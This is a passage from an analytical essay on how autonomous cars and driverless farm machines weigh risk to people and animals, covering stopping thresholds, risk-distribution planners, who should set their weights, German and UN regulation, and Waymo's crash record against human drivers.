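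Bendel's example is a car, and the tree covers only braking. The car checks whether anything is in its lane less than 40 metres ahead. If it detects a human being there, it makes an emergency stop. The tree contains no further questions about people, because Bendel doesn't want cars to rank them.

The car should avoid hitting larger animals and give special consideration to rare species, but it doesn't brake for insects or molluscs. Braking for insects would cost too much and defeat the purpose of driving, since the car might stand still for much of the summer. The car also brakes for large inanimate objects, which could damage it and endanger its passengers. Bendel admits that a nail can do a lot of damage too, but leaves such cases out to keep the tree manageable.

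The great advantage of a decision tree is that people can inspect it. Anyone who thinks a hedgehog deserves as much protection as a deer can find the question where the designer decided otherwise, read the reason and dispute it.

The numbers in the tree need as much scrutiny as the categories. Bendel says a formula should replace the fixed 40 metres, which may be too short at high speeds and too long at low ones. Ignoring any delay in the software, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 40 metres from about 90 km/h. From 130 km/h, it would still be travelling at about 93 km/h when it reached the person.

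Bendel also concedes that many people would rather run over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten, a feeling that size and rarity don't capture. He sees some benefit in this, because an ugly animal may be rare or important to its ecosystem. A more serious weakness, which he mentions only briefly, is that the question "Is it an animal?" must be answered yes or no, even though measurements can be uncertain.

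### The stopping threshold

A machine that is unsure whether an object is an animal can use a threshold to decide when to stop. Let p be the probability that the object is an animal, H the harm of hitting it, and c the loss from stopping. The expected harm of carrying on is p × H, so the machine stops when p × H is greater than c, or equivalently when p is greater than c / H.

Suppose a stop costs the farmer 2 euros in lost time and the designer puts the harm of killing a fawn at 400 euros. The mower then stops whenever the probability of a fawn is above 0.5%. If the designer puts the harm at 40 euros, the mower stops only when the probability is above 5%.

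A threshold of 0.5% can be worthwhile even when nearly all the stops are false alarms. Suppose the mower meets a run of warm spots that each have a 0.6% chance of being a fawn. It would stop about 167 times for every fawn it saved, at a cost of about 333 euros, which is still less than 400. With the lower figure for H, it would mow through all of them and kill a fawn about once in every 167 spots.

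H has to cover everything that is bad about the fawn's death, including its pain, so it is not the animal's market price. No instrument can measure how bad the death is, but any threshold for stopping the mower implies a figure. If each stop costs 2 euros and the mower stops only when the probability of a fawn is above 2%, the implied value of H is 100 euros.

The formula also depends on the probabilities being right. If the software assigns a 0.3% probability to spots that turn out to be fawns 1% of the time, the mower will kill animals it should have spared, even though the designer chose H carefully. The simple version also allows only two actions. A mower might instead send the farmer a picture and stop only if the farmer sees a fawn. If a quick look costs 50 cents of the farmer's time and H is 400 euros, asking is the cheapest option for any probability between about 0.13% and 75%. Asking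 would therefore handle nearly all the doubtful cases, provided the farmer answers in time.

For people, the same arithmetic gives a threshold close to zero. If somebody entered 4 million euros for a child's life, the mower would stop whenever the chance that a child was present exceeded one in two million, so the designer might as well skip the calculation.

The cost of stopping a car is harder to calculate because it includes danger to people. Suppose braking gently for a dog costs 2 euros and the designer values the harm to the dog at 1,000 euros. The car should then brake if the chance that a dog is there is above 0.2%. Now suppose the car has to brake hard with another car close behind. If this has a one in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, and the designer values the injury at 100,000 euros, the expected injury adds 100 euros to the cost of braking and the threshold rises to about 10%.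 Weighing one party's risk against another's in this way calls for a more general method.

### Planning by risk distribution

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that compares how different trajectories, meaning the car's path and speed over the next few seconds, divide risk among road users. The planner generates many trajectories and calculates the risk that each one poses to every road user. It sets aside those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no others are left, and gives each remaining one a penalty score. The car briefly follows the trajectory with the lowest score, and then the planner repeats the process.

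Risk here is also p × H, but p is the probability of a collision and H is the expected injury on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated H from American crash data. H depends on the two parties' masses and speeds, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the formula puts the pedestrian's sudden change in speed at about 48 km/h and the car's at about 2 km/h. The planner ignores property damage and personal characteristics such as age and sex.

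When acceptable trajectories are available, the total cost combines risk, comfort and mobility, which means getting to the destination quickly. An engineer who gives mobility more weight therefore accepts more risk to people for each minute saved. If every trajectory exceeds the maximum, the planner considers only risk. The risk cost is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where each w is a weight. J_B is the average risk to all road users. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises trajectories that put most of the danger on one person. J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that the designer chooses.

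The last term, J_R, gives less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger. A pedestrian who breaks a traffic rule or a driver who follows too closely gets a responsibility value between 0 and 1. Motor vehicles always get a small value because they bring more danger to the road. The value stays below 1 so that the car never completely ignores anyone's risk. The researchers acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is fleeing danger, and that the car may not be able to tell them apart.

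They also say that the car will never try to increase the risk to a responsible person for no benefit. This holds only if J_B and J_R are on the same scale, but the paper's equations divide J_B by the number of road users and leave J_R undivided, which is probably a slip in the notation. If a programmer copied the equations literally, then in a scene with ten road users, the risk to a jaywalker with a responsibility of 0.5 would count negatively in these two terms combined, so they would favor trajectories that endangered him.

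Much depends on the weights. For example, a car might have two possible routes past a pedestrian. The percentages are risks of equally serious injury.

| | Pedestrian | Passenger | Total | Greatest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8 points |
| Route B | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.5 points |

Route A has the lowest total risk, which suits anyone who wants as few injuries as possible, while route B suits anyone who cares most about the person in the most danger, because that person's risk is lowest there. If the planner used only the average and the difference, with equal weights, route A would score 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and route B would score 0.65 + 0.5 = 1.15, so the car would take route B for its lower score. It would switch to route A only if the difference had less than a sixth of the weight of the average.

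The J_M term would not settle the choice of route, because it depends on the greatest harm rather than the greatest risk, and the car could hit the pedestrian on either route. Harm grows with speed, so the term mainly favours routes on which a collision would be slow.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with equal weights and without the responsibility term. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks in each group, since most of the others were close to zero. The ethical planner left the car with about as much risk as the selfish one, while people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. When the researchers measured harm from the simulated crashes, the advantage for pedestrians and cyclists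 over the selfish planner largely disappeared, which they attribute partly to the small number of crashes.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. The planner may have the car's exact path, but a driver whose blind spot the car is passing through doesn't know it. They simulated 683 scenarios with a planner that could minimise the car's own risk, the risk as others would see it, or a balance of both. In one, at a T-junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle when the planner took only the car's own risk into account, and waited when it also included the other vehicle's.

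With the balanced setting, the car faced 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than with the selfish one, and the risk to every other road user fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. The purely altruistic setting produced the highest overall risk because it shifted so much risk to the car. These results support a middle course, but in both sets of simulations the other road users didn't react to the car, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how well others could predict its movements. Real drivers brake and swerve, so the figures may be quite different on a road.

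A driverless tractor has no passenger to protect and can usually stop, so the conflict between routes A and B rarely arises in a field. The most important weight on a farm sets how much risk to people counts against the time the work takes.

### Should the owner choose?

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights open. They think a social consensus should determine them, but suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different ones. Charisi and colleagues say that a machine's designers, its users and the regulators who keep order in society all have a stake in how it behaves.

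Bendel (2017) favours leaving some choices to owners. *LADYBIRD* describes a robot vacuum cleaner that would stop for ladybirds. Bendel rejects the claim that moral machines need a global ethics, because in many situations in the house and garden only the owner's morality counts. Buyers could choose between machines as they do between ordinary and organic food, and somebody who wants to suck up spiders could have the cleaner modified.

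The argument is convincing for other people, since nobody outside the home is affected, but less so for the animals. If a farmer could set H to zero, the mower would never stop for a fawn, and all the harm from that choice would fall on the fawn. But a farmer who raises H harms nobody else and pays for the extra stops. A maker could therefore fix a minimum and let owners choose anything above it. Engineers could check such a design in advance because, as Charisi and colleagues note, they can verify that settings chosen by customers don't violate more general principles.

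In a car, the owner's setting affects everyone nearby. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) reports that Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for a mandatory setting because free choice could leave everybody worse off. Each owner might choose a selfish setting, even though all of them would prefer that everyone chose a more altruistic one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that if all cars are altruistic, each owner has a 10 in a million chance of dying in a crash each year. Making your own car selfish lowers your risk by 2 in a million, whatever others do. If everyone else's car is selfish, your risk rises by 5 in a million. Each owner therefore gains by choosing the selfish setting, but when all of them do, each faces a risk of 13 in a million. A law requiring the altruistic setting would return everyone's risk to 10 in a million.

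This argument for a mandatory setting works only if selfish cars add more risk to others than they remove for their owners. If a selfish setting lowered your own risk by 6 and other people's selfish cars raised it by 5, every owner's risk would fall from 10 to 9. A pedestrian without a car would face the extra 5 and gain nothing, whether or not owners benefited overall. Pedestrians therefore need a different argument, which is that people shouldn't be able to make themselves safer by endangering others. That seems a better argument anyway, because it doesn't depend on these numbers.

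The reasoning also applies to sprayers. Every farmer would save time with a generous wind limit on their own machine but would prefer their neighbours to have a strict one, so all of them might be better off with one legal limit. The same reasoning gives farmers much less reason to protect fawns, which can't offer them anything in return.

### Should the maker choose?

If owners can't change the settings and the law doesn't prescribe them, the maker decides. Makers understand the software best and can test a setting before they release it. But they sell cars and rides to the people inside, not to pedestrians. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that this gives developers a reason to program a selfish distribution of risk. A tractor maker has a similar reason to give avoiding stops a high weight and protecting wildlife a low one, since delays cost farmers money.

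Makers also set priorities by accident. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, lists several ways a car can end up protecting some people less well than others. Children are harder to detect because they are smaller. The training images may contain too few examples of some groups, and an overall test score can hide poor results for people of a particular size or skin tone. If the camera misses a child, giving everyone equal weight in the planning formula doesn't protect that child. Hölzer concludes that policymakers have to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable, because engineers can reduce it but can't eliminate it.

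### Whose attitude to risk?

Thoma points out that even if everyone agreed on the value of each outcome, people would still differ in how they feel about risk. Someone may prefer a guaranteed 100 pounds to a 50% chance of 300, although the gamble is worth 150 on average, and few would call that irrational. Engineers normally program machines to choose the best average outcome, which leaves no room for such caution, and the stopping threshold works the same way.

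Thoma's example is a self-driving car approaching a person who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing this person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in a car coming up from behind. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing, so a machine that minimizes expected deaths changes lanes. Thoma believes many people would stay, even after thinking about it, to rule out killing two. She considers this neither irrational nor immoral.

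The choice is different for someone who makes or regulates a whole fleet. If the same situation occurs 100,000 times, staying in lane leads to about 300 deaths and changing lanes to about 200. Thoma calculates that changing lanes has about a 0.7% chance of causing more than 250. If every car stayed in lane, as a cautious individual driver might, more people would almost certainly die.

Gogoll and Müller's argument can't remove this conflict. The car owners they describe would all agree to a common setting because each of them would benefit, but Thoma's cautious driver gains nothing in a particular emergency from what other cars do in other emergencies. Thoma doesn't choose between the two approaches. More people will probably die if machines copy the caution of individuals. But if makers or governments impose the average, they take over decisions that individuals used to make, and owners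 may have to live with a death that their car risked against their judgement.

The people in danger deserve more attention here than the owner's feelings. Someone who is as likely to be at the roadside as in the other car is less likely to die if the fleet changes lanes, which is a good reason to go by averages in traffic. But changing lanes shifts all of the risk from people on foot to people in cars, so someone who never walks along a road would be safer under the cautious policy. The total therefore can't settle everything, just as it couldn't settle the choice between routes A and B.

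A cautious owner is much easier to accommodate on a farm. A farmer who can't bear to find a dead fawn can lower the mower's threshold from 0.5% to 0.1%. The farmer loses some working time, but no one else is worse off.

### The objection from moral disagreement

Some people object that nobody has the authority to set these priorities for everyone, because people disagree about them. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes that drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and policymakers may rank safety, legality, efficiency and social norms differently. Hölzer asks whether each country would need its own version of the cars if moral judgements vary between cultures.

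Thoma describes two ways for a government to stay neutral when reasonable people disagree. It can let individuals decide, or look for a common rule that each could accept from their own point of view. Letting individuals decide works for the vacuum cleaner and, above some minimum, the mower, but it works badly for the car because a cyclist who disagrees with a driver's setting can't choose to avoid that car.

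People who disagree about how to choose between routes A and B in the example above can still agree that the car should first look for a route they would all prefer. A route C that gave the pedestrian a 0.3% risk and the passenger a 0.2% risk would have the lowest total risk, the lowest maximum risk and the smallest difference between the two people's risks. Slowing down early often creates a route like this and adds only a few seconds to the trip.

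Traffic rules already settle questions about risk on which people disagree. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that speed limits and rules on safe distances weigh risk against the flow of traffic. Many people think their local speed limit is too high or too low, but few conclude that there shouldn't be one. Disagreement is a good reason to set a machine's weights publicly and allow for changing them later, but not to leave them to each manufacturer, who would impose one view on everyone without asking.

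### The German rules

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life above animals and property, so a car must accept damage to either if this prevents injury to a person. In an unavoidable accident, they forbid any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It thought that a genuine choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question.

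Such rules stem partly from a concern for human dignity. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019) discusses the principle that nobody may be degraded to a mere object and that all people are of equal worth. If the law allowed algorithms to make life-and-death decisions, people could take this as approval of valuing some lives more than others.

A statute followed in 2021. As Hölzer summarises it, a self-driving car needs an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of the importance of what is at stake, with human life as the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. These requirements rule out a car programmed to favour the young, but they don't mention how many people are in danger.

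The more detailed rules are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance last amended in May 2026. It requires the car to avoid collisions with people wherever it can do so by emergency braking, or by swerving without endangering its occupants or anyone else. If the car could save its occupants only by endangering the lives of others, it may not treat protecting those others as less important than protecting its occupants.

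This outlaws the most selfish setting in the situation where owners might want it most, but it doesn't settle the choice between routes A and B. An engineer who minimises the total treats the pedestrian and the passenger equally, and one who minimises the greatest risk doesn't put the pedestrian second either. Both could probably claim to comply, so the maker still decides which method to use.

The Federal Motor Transport Authority can at least check what manufacturers have chosen, because they must give it access to their software and algorithms on request. This partly closes the loophole that Misselhorn worried about, where a company hides a moral decision in a secret technical setting.

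International rules leave less room for choice in emergencies. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, which Hölzer describes, allows a car to swerve only if this is at least as safe for everyone as braking, doesn't cause another collision in the car's predicted path, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, concludes that cars should brake by default because they can't yet reliably predict what will happen if they swerve. Braking by default would make the choice of weights matter less in the last second before a crash, but not in ordinary driving.

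The German ordinance requires the car to detect animals, predict their movements and include them in its risk assessment, but the duty to avoid collisions mentions only other road users and uninvolved third parties. The ordinance also applies only to public roads, so it does not cover a driverless mower in a private meadow. It leaves the maker and the farmer to decide how much to value a fawn.

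## Do machines harm fewer people than the humans they replace?

Disputes about weights and swerving can look minor beside the number of people who die in traffic. About 36,640 died on American roads in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (NHTSA is the federal road safety regulator). The most common argument for letting machines drive starts from figures like this one:

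1. Human drivers kill and injure many people.
2. Machines doing the same driving would kill and injure fewer.
3. If handing over a task would prevent many deaths, and nothing of similar importance counts against it, people should hand it over.
4. So people should hand driving over to machines, including the moral decisions that driving involves.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and people often leave the third unstated. The second is an empirical claim that can hold for one company's cars in Phoenix but not for another's in Oslo.

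Crash statistics measure driving as a whole, not the moral decisions within it. A car could be much better than people at noticing pedestrians, slightly worse at judging how much room to give a cyclist, and still hurt fewer people overall. A car in traffic has to both notice people and make such judgments, whereas a tractor that stops and waits leaves the judgments to the farmer. Even if the argument from safety succeeds, it therefore supports delegating less to a tractor than to a car.

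### Waymo's cars against human drivers

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its publisher, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is a research body that American car insurers fund.

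Waymo's own safety researchers wrote the largest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025). It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. The biggest improvement over human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the newest comparison from outside the company. It had to account for a difference in how crashes are reported. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact involving their driverless cars, whereas human drivers never report more than half of their crashes to the police. Dividing reported crashes by miles would therefore make driverless cars look far worse than they are.

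The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They kept 159 crashes, including the doubtful ones. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver on board. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the period, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

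| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Crashes with an injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Crashes with a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Crashes with a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

A ratio of 0.32 means that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference, because even the top of the interval is a 60% reduction. The cars ran into someone from behind only twice in 50 million miles. But the intervals for pedestrians and cyclists both include 1, so there were too few miles to show whether the cars were safer for either group.

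Waymo reports that, over 271.3 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The 95% reduction means about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the human benchmark. If that benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%.

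### How many crashes would people have had?

The human benchmark is the weak point in these percentages. Waymo assumes that human drivers on its routes would have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.49. For San Francisco, Waymo's figure is 6.71, more than five times Teoh and colleagues' 1.27.

Waymo makes two adjustments that the IIHS researchers don't. It assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the police-reported figure by 47%. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. The IIHS researchers averaged over whole urban areas.

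Both choices are defensible, but the estimated safety benefit depends heavily on them. If you compare Waymo's own injury rate, 0.67 per million miles, with the IIHS benchmark of 1.49, the reduction is 55% instead of 82%. This comparison surely understates the benefit, because Waymo's count includes slight injuries that police never recorded. Waymo's rate is still much lower, so the second premise looks sound for injuries in general on the surface streets of these cities.

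The evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do seems weaker for cyclists. Waymo counted 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, where its benchmark predicts 65. The IIHS rate for human drivers predicts only about 14 over the same distance, and luck could explain the difference between 9 and 14. For pedestrians, the same comparison gives 7 crashes against about 23, which luck would not easily explain. Waymo's benchmark is probably more accurate for cyclists, because they tend to ride in the central districts where the taxis work, but the claimed 86% reduction depends on the benchmark's adjustment for where the taxis drive.

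Another criticism is that many of the cars were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82%. This is a good reply because empty seats can explain part of the drop in injuries but not a similar drop in violent collisions.

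Some of the human drivers in the benchmark were drunk, texting or speeding. Teoh and colleagues point out that a machine can beat this average without being as safe as a good driver. A crash rate for good drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis should compare them with the drivers it has, but a careful driver deciding whether to let a machine drive has reason to want a stricter test.

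The results also don't carry over to places or companies that nobody has studied. None of Waymo's established cities gets much snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published the miles driven on roads with each speed limit, which would show how much this difference matters. Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million miles without a supervisor by October 2026, roughly 1% of Waymo's distance.

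Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought a person might have reported, but no one outside the company can say whether that was a high number for the distance its cars drove. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and its driverless service ended that October. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators. But a company can have a reassuring mix and still crash too often, so the method can't test the second premise by itself.

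### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a girl outside her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board that she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it into the Waymo's path.

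Waymo argued that the crash showed the benefit of its technology. The company said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and it estimated from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). A collision at 14 mph involves more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph.

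The comparison starts when the girl appears, with both drivers already doing 17 mph. But an attentive driver who saw a queue of parents' cars, other children and a crossing guard might have slowed down earlier. Under steady braking, a car can stop from just under 16 mph in the distance it takes to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph. So on Waymo's figures, its car might have avoided touching her if it had been going a little over 1 mph slower. The slower-reacting human in Waymo's model would have had to approach at under 10 mph to avoid her.

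These calculations are rough, since the speeds are approximate and the girl was moving, but they show why the car's approach speed matters as much as how quickly it reacts. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, including how it treats speed limits.

An older IIHS analysis of more than 5,000 crashes, reported by Automotive Fleet, estimated that only about a third resulted from mistakes that automated cars would avoid simply by seeing better and never getting drunk or falling asleep. To avoid the rest, engineers would have to program the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Waymo's record suggests that a company can prevent much more than a third of crashes. If the IIHS estimate is roughly right, though, much of that success comes from cautious programming, and a manufacturer that put speed first could lose it even with the same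 sensors.

### School buses

Crash statistics don't count dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In American states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, recorded 23 cases of Waymos driving past these stopped buses, and Atlanta's schools recorded nine. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, but the violations in Austin continued, Blad reports.

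On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, describes it as a test of the software fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in The Machine Record's online registry of incidents. Waymo had reported no collisions.

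Human drivers also pass stopped buses. Federal investigators found that in one of the Austin cases, on 12 January 2026, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as the Waymo. The Waymo initially stopped, but moved off after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus was not signalling. So the violations don't prove that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around buses.

Autonomous vehicles err differently from human drivers. A fine may teach a human driver to obey the stop sign on a school bus, but a fault in a fleet's shared software lasts until engineers remove it, and in this case their first attempt seems to have failed. A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still share a weakness in one rare situation, and the people who meet that situation most often may be children.

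### Why deaths are harder to compare

The safety argument is usually about deaths, but deaths are rare enough that even Waymo's mileage hardly settles the matter. Suppose people cause r deaths per mile. If a machine were exactly as deadly as people, the chance that it would drive n miles without killing anyone would be e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a machine with no deaths needs to drive

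n = 3 / r

miles before anyone can be 95% confident that it is less deadly than people. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this gives the often-quoted figure of 275 million miles. For the whole of 2025, the American rate was 1.10, which gives 273 million. It fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half of 2026*, and this raises the requirement to 294 million.

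Waymo's total at the end of June 2026 was about 23 million miles short of that. The company says its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they have probably covered the difference since. But it also says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately, and the formula leaves out two complications.

The formula works only if nobody has died. After one death, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 465 million miles, and after two to about 617 million, so the result depends heavily on which deaths count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) describes a crash in Los Angeles the month before,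 in which another car struck a pedestrian pushing a cart, swerved across the road and ran into a Waymo. The woman was critically injured. In Phoenix in November, a speeding driver hit a Waymo stopped at an intersection and suffered life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

There seems to be little the Waymo could have done in any of these crashes. But leaving them out would bias the comparison, because the human statistics also include drivers who were not at fault. Researchers can either count every vehicle involved or try to assign blame, as long as they use the same method for Waymos and human drivers. Both Waymo and Teoh and colleagues count every vehicle.

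The national death rate is also a poor match for city taxis. It covers every kind of road, including freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison, and it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers on surface streets in Waymo's cities were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. With this benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

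Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 over that distance, so there was about a one in three chance of seeing none even if the cars were as deadly as people. At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If the cars had one or none over that distance, it would be good evidence that they are less deadly, while two would leave some doubt.

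The formula also shows only that a machine is safer than people, not how much safer. The machine would have to drive twice as far without a death to show, with the same confidence, that it causes fewer than half as many deaths per mile. Until then, serious injuries are the best substitute. They have many of the same causes as deaths, and 3 crashes when 58 were expected would be hard to explain if the machines were no safer than people.

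### Farms

Farm work is already dangerous when people operate the machines. In 2023, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 448 deaths among workers in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. That is about 20 for every 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 3.5 across all American jobs. Loggers and fishing crews raise the rate because their work is especially dangerous, so the rate for farming alone is different.

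Removing the driver would prevent some of these deaths. Tractors roll over on slopes and at the edges of ditches, and crush their drivers. A driverless tractor can also roll over, but nobody is aboard to be crushed, to fall off and be run over, or to breathe in the spray.

Other farm deaths have nothing to do with driving. Cattle trample people, roofs give way under them, and grain buries them in storage bins. An autonomous tractor doesn't reduce these dangers, and it may increase the risk of trampling if the farmer spends the time it saves with the cattle.

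Driverless machines could make a third group of accidents either more or less common. Tractors run over workers and children in farmyards, sometimes because the driver can't see behind the machine. Cameras on every side should help, provided the software recognises a small child crouching in the mud. People also lose limbs or die when they reach into machinery to clear a blockage. Driverless machines still get blocked, and a person who walks out to clear one may be less sure when it will restart than a driver who has just climbed down from the cab with the key.

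A fair comparison should also include safer tractors with drivers. A protective frame and a seat belt prevent most deaths when a tractor rolls over, and they cost far less than a self-driving system. Autonomous tractors therefore prevent rollover deaths mainly among farmers who would otherwise have kept using an old tractor without a frame, and those farmers will probably not be the first to buy autonomous ones.

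No one knows whether autonomous farm machines injure fewer people in practice. NHTSA's reporting order applies to public roads, and there seems to be no equivalent for farms that records both injuries and hours of work. Few or no reported accidents would mean little unless we also knew how many hours the machines had worked.

A rate of 20.3 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers is about one death for every 10 million hours of work. By the formula for deaths, a fleet of driverless tractors would need about 30 million hours without a death to show that it was safer than that. The five tractors at U.S. Sugar would take more than 670 years to reach that total, even if they never stopped. Many farm deaths don't involve a tractor, so the death rate for tractor work may be lower and the wait longer. Makers could learn more quickly by recording near misses, such as each time a machine stopped within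 a metre of someone.

Driverless haul trucks in mines are perhaps the closest comparison for driverless farm machines, since they are heavy, work off the public road and have carried ore in Western Australia since 2008. But a mine controls who comes in, trains everyone on the site and can fit every vehicle with equipment that broadcasts its position. A good safety record there would support using driverless machines on a large estate with locked gates, but would be much weaker evidence for using them in a field with a footpath, where untrained walkers and their dogs may be present.

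The safety argument for autonomous tractors therefore rests mostly on reasoning about causes. That reasoning is quite strong for the person who would have been in the cab but weak for everyone else near the machine.

### Does human driving need justifying?

In the 2017 paper *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard argue on safety grounds that it is wrong to sell driverless cars as long as they are more dangerous than human drivers. Once the cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, they argue, it should be illegal for people to drive.

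The paper's title sums up its reasoning. If a company sold a robot driver that got tired, looked at its phone and sometimes drove after drinking, no government would allow it on the road once a much safer robot was available. Human drivers impose the same risks on others, and being killed by a person is just as bad for a pedestrian as being killed by a robot. So once the safer option exists, anyone who wants to drive must justify the extra danger.

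The case for banning human driving depends on the danger to third parties, because people may generally take risks with their own lives, for instance by climbing mountains. The argument is much weaker for tractors, since the person most at risk from a farmer's driving is often the farmer, who may prefer to keep driving despite the danger. It is stronger against an employer who sends a worker to mow a steep bank when a driverless mower could do it, because the employer saves money by putting the worker at risk.

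Banning human driving because of the average driver's record seems unfair to a careful driver who has half as many injury crashes. If Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than average is right, its cars would still be much safer than this driver, but if the true figure is 55%, the two would be nearly equal. Uncertainty about the benchmark therefore matters a lot to whether human driving should be banned, though it hardly affects whether robotaxis should be allowed.

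A ban on human driving would also be reasonable only if people had an alternative. Someone in a snowy village with no robotaxi service doesn't have one, and the evidence doesn't show that robotaxis would be safer there. Sparrow and Howard's conclusion could at most apply street by street, starting in places like central Phoenix.

A more basic objection is that the remaining risk would fall partly on different people. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some city and machines would kill 20. Since machines make different mistakes, some of those 20 would have lived if a person had been driving, and their families could truthfully say so.

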